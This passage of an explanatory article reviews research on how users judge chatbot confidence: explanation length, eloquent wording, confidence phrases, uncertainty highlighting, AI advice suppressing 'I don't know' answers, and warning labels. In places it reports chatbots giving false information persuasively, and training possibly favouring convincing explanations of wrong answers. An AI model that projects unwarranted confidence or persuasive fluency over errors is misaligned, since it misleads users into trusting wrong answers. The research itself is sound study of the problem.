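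The choice of questions probably widened the calibration gap. Steyvers and colleagues picked questions that spread the models' confidence fairly evenly from low to high, so the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who expected a chatbot to do as well as usual would have overestimated its accuracy. This doesn't explain the discrimination gap, because a reader can overestimate every answer and still have more confidence in the right ones than the wrong ones.

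Steyvers and colleagues suggest two reasons why a model's explanations may be too convincing, but they tested neither. People who compare responses during chat training tend to prefer detailed ones, so the training may favour such explanations. Or a model that has already written an answer may continue with text that fits it, which produces a confident argument for that answer whether or not it is correct.

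### Length and fluency

The other 179 participants read explanations of three lengths. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34, while the shortest version gave only the answer and how sure the model was. The longer the explanation, the more participants trusted it, but the added length didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version.

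A friendly manner can have a similar effect. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that Liao and Sundar asked 477 people to help test what they described as a new AI health assistant. The assistant gave everyone false information, in one case that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. People who used a more conversational version found the information more credible.

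Communication scientists at Radboud University compared an eloquent chatbot that gave wrong information with a curt one that gave correct answers. Users rated the two equally highly, according to the university's *ChatGPT and other AI chatbots*, which suggests that eloquence made up for the errors. Some users may have noticed errors and still preferred the eloquent chatbot, so the ratings don't show that the errors went unnoticed.

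### Matching the wording to the confidence

Steyvers and colleagues also varied how sure the explanations sounded. Participants gave the highest estimates to answers that began "I am sure", lower ones to "I am somewhat sure" and the lowest to "I am not sure". In this experiment the wording had nothing to do with the model's real confidence, because the researchers showed each question with different wordings to different people. They then used the same data to simulate a chatbot whose wording did match:

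1. Choose two cutoffs for the model's confidence.
2. Assign "not sure" to answers below the lower cutoff, "sure" to those above the upper one, and "somewhat sure" to those in between.
3. Discard every estimate from a participant who had seen a different wording for that answer.
4. Calculate the ECE and AUROC of the remaining estimates.

Both gaps narrowed for all three models, although readers were generally still less well calibrated than the model. This is good evidence that plain phrases can carry useful information, but the remaining estimates came from people who had also seen many misleading phrases. People who used a consistently honest chatbot might learn over time to give its expressions of doubt more weight, or they might stop noticing them.

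Participants did not answer more accurately when their beliefs about the model improved. In the multiple-choice experiments, they also picked their own answers, and they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Keeping only the answers with matched wording did not raise participants' accuracy.

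The task explains much of this, because participants had to pick one of four options and were meant to use their own knowledge and the model's response. Suppose the model picks B and a reader correctly concludes that B has only a 40% chance of being right. A reader who knows nothing about the subject should still choose B, because the other three options average 20% each. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful to someone who can do something else, such as look it up, call a doctor or leave the question blank.

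### Phrases, percentages and highlights

Small differences in wording can change people's behaviour a lot. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people relied on an answer after different opening phrases, in a simulated trivia task that did not use real model output. The table shows some of the results.

| Opening phrase | Share of cases in which people relied on the answer |
|---|---|
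| I'm not completely sure, maybe it's | 0% |
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I'm fairly sure it's | 68% |
| I would answer it's | 68% |
| I'm pretty confident it's | 84% |
| I'm sure it's | 88% |
| I am certain it's | 96% |

People relied on "pretty confident" far more often than on "pretty sure", though a developer might treat the two phrases as interchangeable. The smaller differences between phrases may be chance, because all the percentages are multiples of four, as they would be with only 25 judgements per phrase. "I'm not sure" was the most common expression of doubt that the researchers collected from chat models. If people almost never rely on an answer that begins this way, the phrase works much like a refusal.

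A percentage avoids some of this ambiguity, and a user can compare it with a threshold. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, describe earlier experiments in which people made many decisions with an AI's help. The participants based their reliance on their own confidence, the AI's expressed confidence and its overall performance, and their strategy was nearly optimal. So people can use graded confidence well, but these participants had many chances to practise, and Steyvers and Kumar think that seeing the consequences of one's decisions matters. Someone who asks a chatbot about chest pain gets much less practice. The percentage also has to be accurate, and language models' stated percentages are often far too high on hard questions.

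Highlighting uncertain words is meant to show readers which parts of an answer to check. An experiment in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compares showing uncertainty for individual tokens, for the relations an answer describes and for the answer as a whole. Marking tokens made participants agree with the AI more often but did not make them better at spotting its errors. Perhaps they assumed the unmarked words were correct. That would be a problem for tools like Obeso and colleagues' probe, which leaves some unsupported details unmarked.

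The other two displays made participants less confident in their own final answers. Participants who saw doubt about relations also clicked fewer links, searched the web less, and reported relying more on the AI, including on its expressed uncertainty. They seem to have used the display as a substitute for checking. That would save effort if the display caught nearly every error, but current detectors don't catch that many.

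### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A user can also abstain from answering. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 participants, on whether AI advice changes how often people abstain. Participants were asked six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. All of them could decline to answer, and some could also get advice from an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash.

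To make the advice wrong, the researchers chose details that people seldom write about online, so that a model trained on text would probably invent an answer. In the first experiment, the model answered live. In the other four, participants saw one of three wrong answers it had given earlier. In the fourth and fifth, the researchers reminded participants of any payment rule at every question, and in the fifth, the advice also appeared automatically.

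| Experiment | Payment for accuracy | "I don't know", no AI | "I don't know", with AI | Right, no AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Second | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Third | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Third | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Fourth | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Fourth | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Fifth | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
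| Fifth | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

Across the unpaid groups, the share of right answers fell from 27.5% without AI to 9.2% with it. So on about 18 of every 100 questions, the advice replaced an answer that would have been right with a wrong one.

Only the third experiment measured confidence. Without AI or payment, participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and were right 28% of the time, so their overall confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, they rated it at 76 and were right 10% of the time.

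Under the payment rule, a right answer earned ten cents, a wrong one lost ten and "I don't know" earned nothing, so participants should have answered only when they were more than 50% sure. Payment led them to ask the AI for advice less often, on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in the third experiment and on 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the fourth. It raised the accuracy of people who had the AI by five to seven percentage points in all three experiments that tested it. In the fourth and fifth experiments, it also led them to say "I don't know" more often, though still far less often than people without AI did.

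Even so, participants did much worse with the AI than without it. In the fourth experiment, paid participants with AI answered 16% of the questions correctly and 76% incorrectly, which under the payment rule is a loss of 36 cents over six questions. Those without AI would have lost about 3 cents, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain the drop in "I don't know" answers, because the advice was nearly always wrong. But participants had no obvious way to know that. People may reasonably expect a chatbot to know about films, and newer models often got most of the six questions right. Under this payment rule, someone who thinks the advice has a 76% chance of being right should take it. The participants' main mistake was probably believing the advice too readily, rather than answering when they thought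 they were likely to be wrong. The researchers also note that nobody has tested whether people abstain as rarely when the advice is usually right. If they do, the drop in "I don't know" answers would matter much less.

The experiments did not vary how sure the advice sounded, so they don't show whether "I'm not sure" before each wrong answer would have made people abstain more. They do give a rough idea of what would happen if a chatbot withheld its wrong answers, because its users would be in much the same position as participants without AI. When nobody was paid, those participants were right about three times as often as participants with AI. A refusal might even work better than having no chatbot, since users could take it as a sign that the question is hard. But withholding correct answers would make users less accurate.

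### Doubt about right answers

Expressed doubt can make people distrust correct answers. This must have happened often in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment, because at least half the answers were correct and they assigned "I am not sure" regardless of whether an answer was correct.

How much users gain by acting on a model's doubts depends on how often the doubted answers are wrong. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and its user ignores the 30 it expresses doubt about. If those 30 are chosen at random, the user can expect to lose 21 right answers and avoid 9 wrong ones. If the chatbot instead expresses doubt where its confidence is low, and only 12 of the 30 are right, the user loses 12 right answers and avoids 18 wrong ones. Ignoring those 30 answers is worthwhile if an error does more than two thirds as much harm as a right answer does good.

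So the objection is a good one against chatbots that hedge out of habit, but weaker against those that express doubt based on a confidence score that ranks answers well. Even then, developers need to choose the wording carefully. An answer with a 60% chance of being right may be the best a user can get, but nearly everyone would reject it if it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's". Fewer would reject it if it began with "I'm pretty sure it's", although about half of the people in the trivia task didn't rely on those answers either.

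### Warnings on every answer

Users may ignore a warning that appears on every answer because, like a confidence score that never changes, it gives them no reason to doubt one answer more than another. Liao and Sundar tested a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, and by itself it did not reduce trust in the chatbot. Some participants instead had a button that checked whether evidence supported the claim. Trust fell only among those who clicked it. When clicking was optional, nearly half did.

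People who choose to click may already have more doubts than those who don't, so the button may not have caused all of that difference. The chatbot gave everyone false information, so any loss of trust counted as an improvement. The experiment can't show whether the button would also make people doubt true claims.

*Fakes of Varying Shades* (2024) reports a more favourable result for general warnings. In an experiment with 419 people, a warning about hallucinations led people to rate texts with minor or major falsehoods as less accurate, but did not significantly change their ratings of genuine texts. This could happen if the warning makes people read more carefully and they know enough to notice what is wrong. It would do less for the asthma patient whom ChatGPT Health advised to wait, because the patient had no way to judge the advice.

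The effect may also wear off. Liao and Sundar's participants each submitted only one prompt, while regular users may see the same warning icon under thousands of answers. If every answer carries the warning and 95 in 100 are right, a user who checks each one will find nothing wrong 19 times out of 20, and has good reason to stop checking. If the warning instead appears only on the ten answers with the lowest confidence, and three of the five errors are among them, three in ten checks will find an error. The user can then catch more than half of the errors with a tenth of the work.
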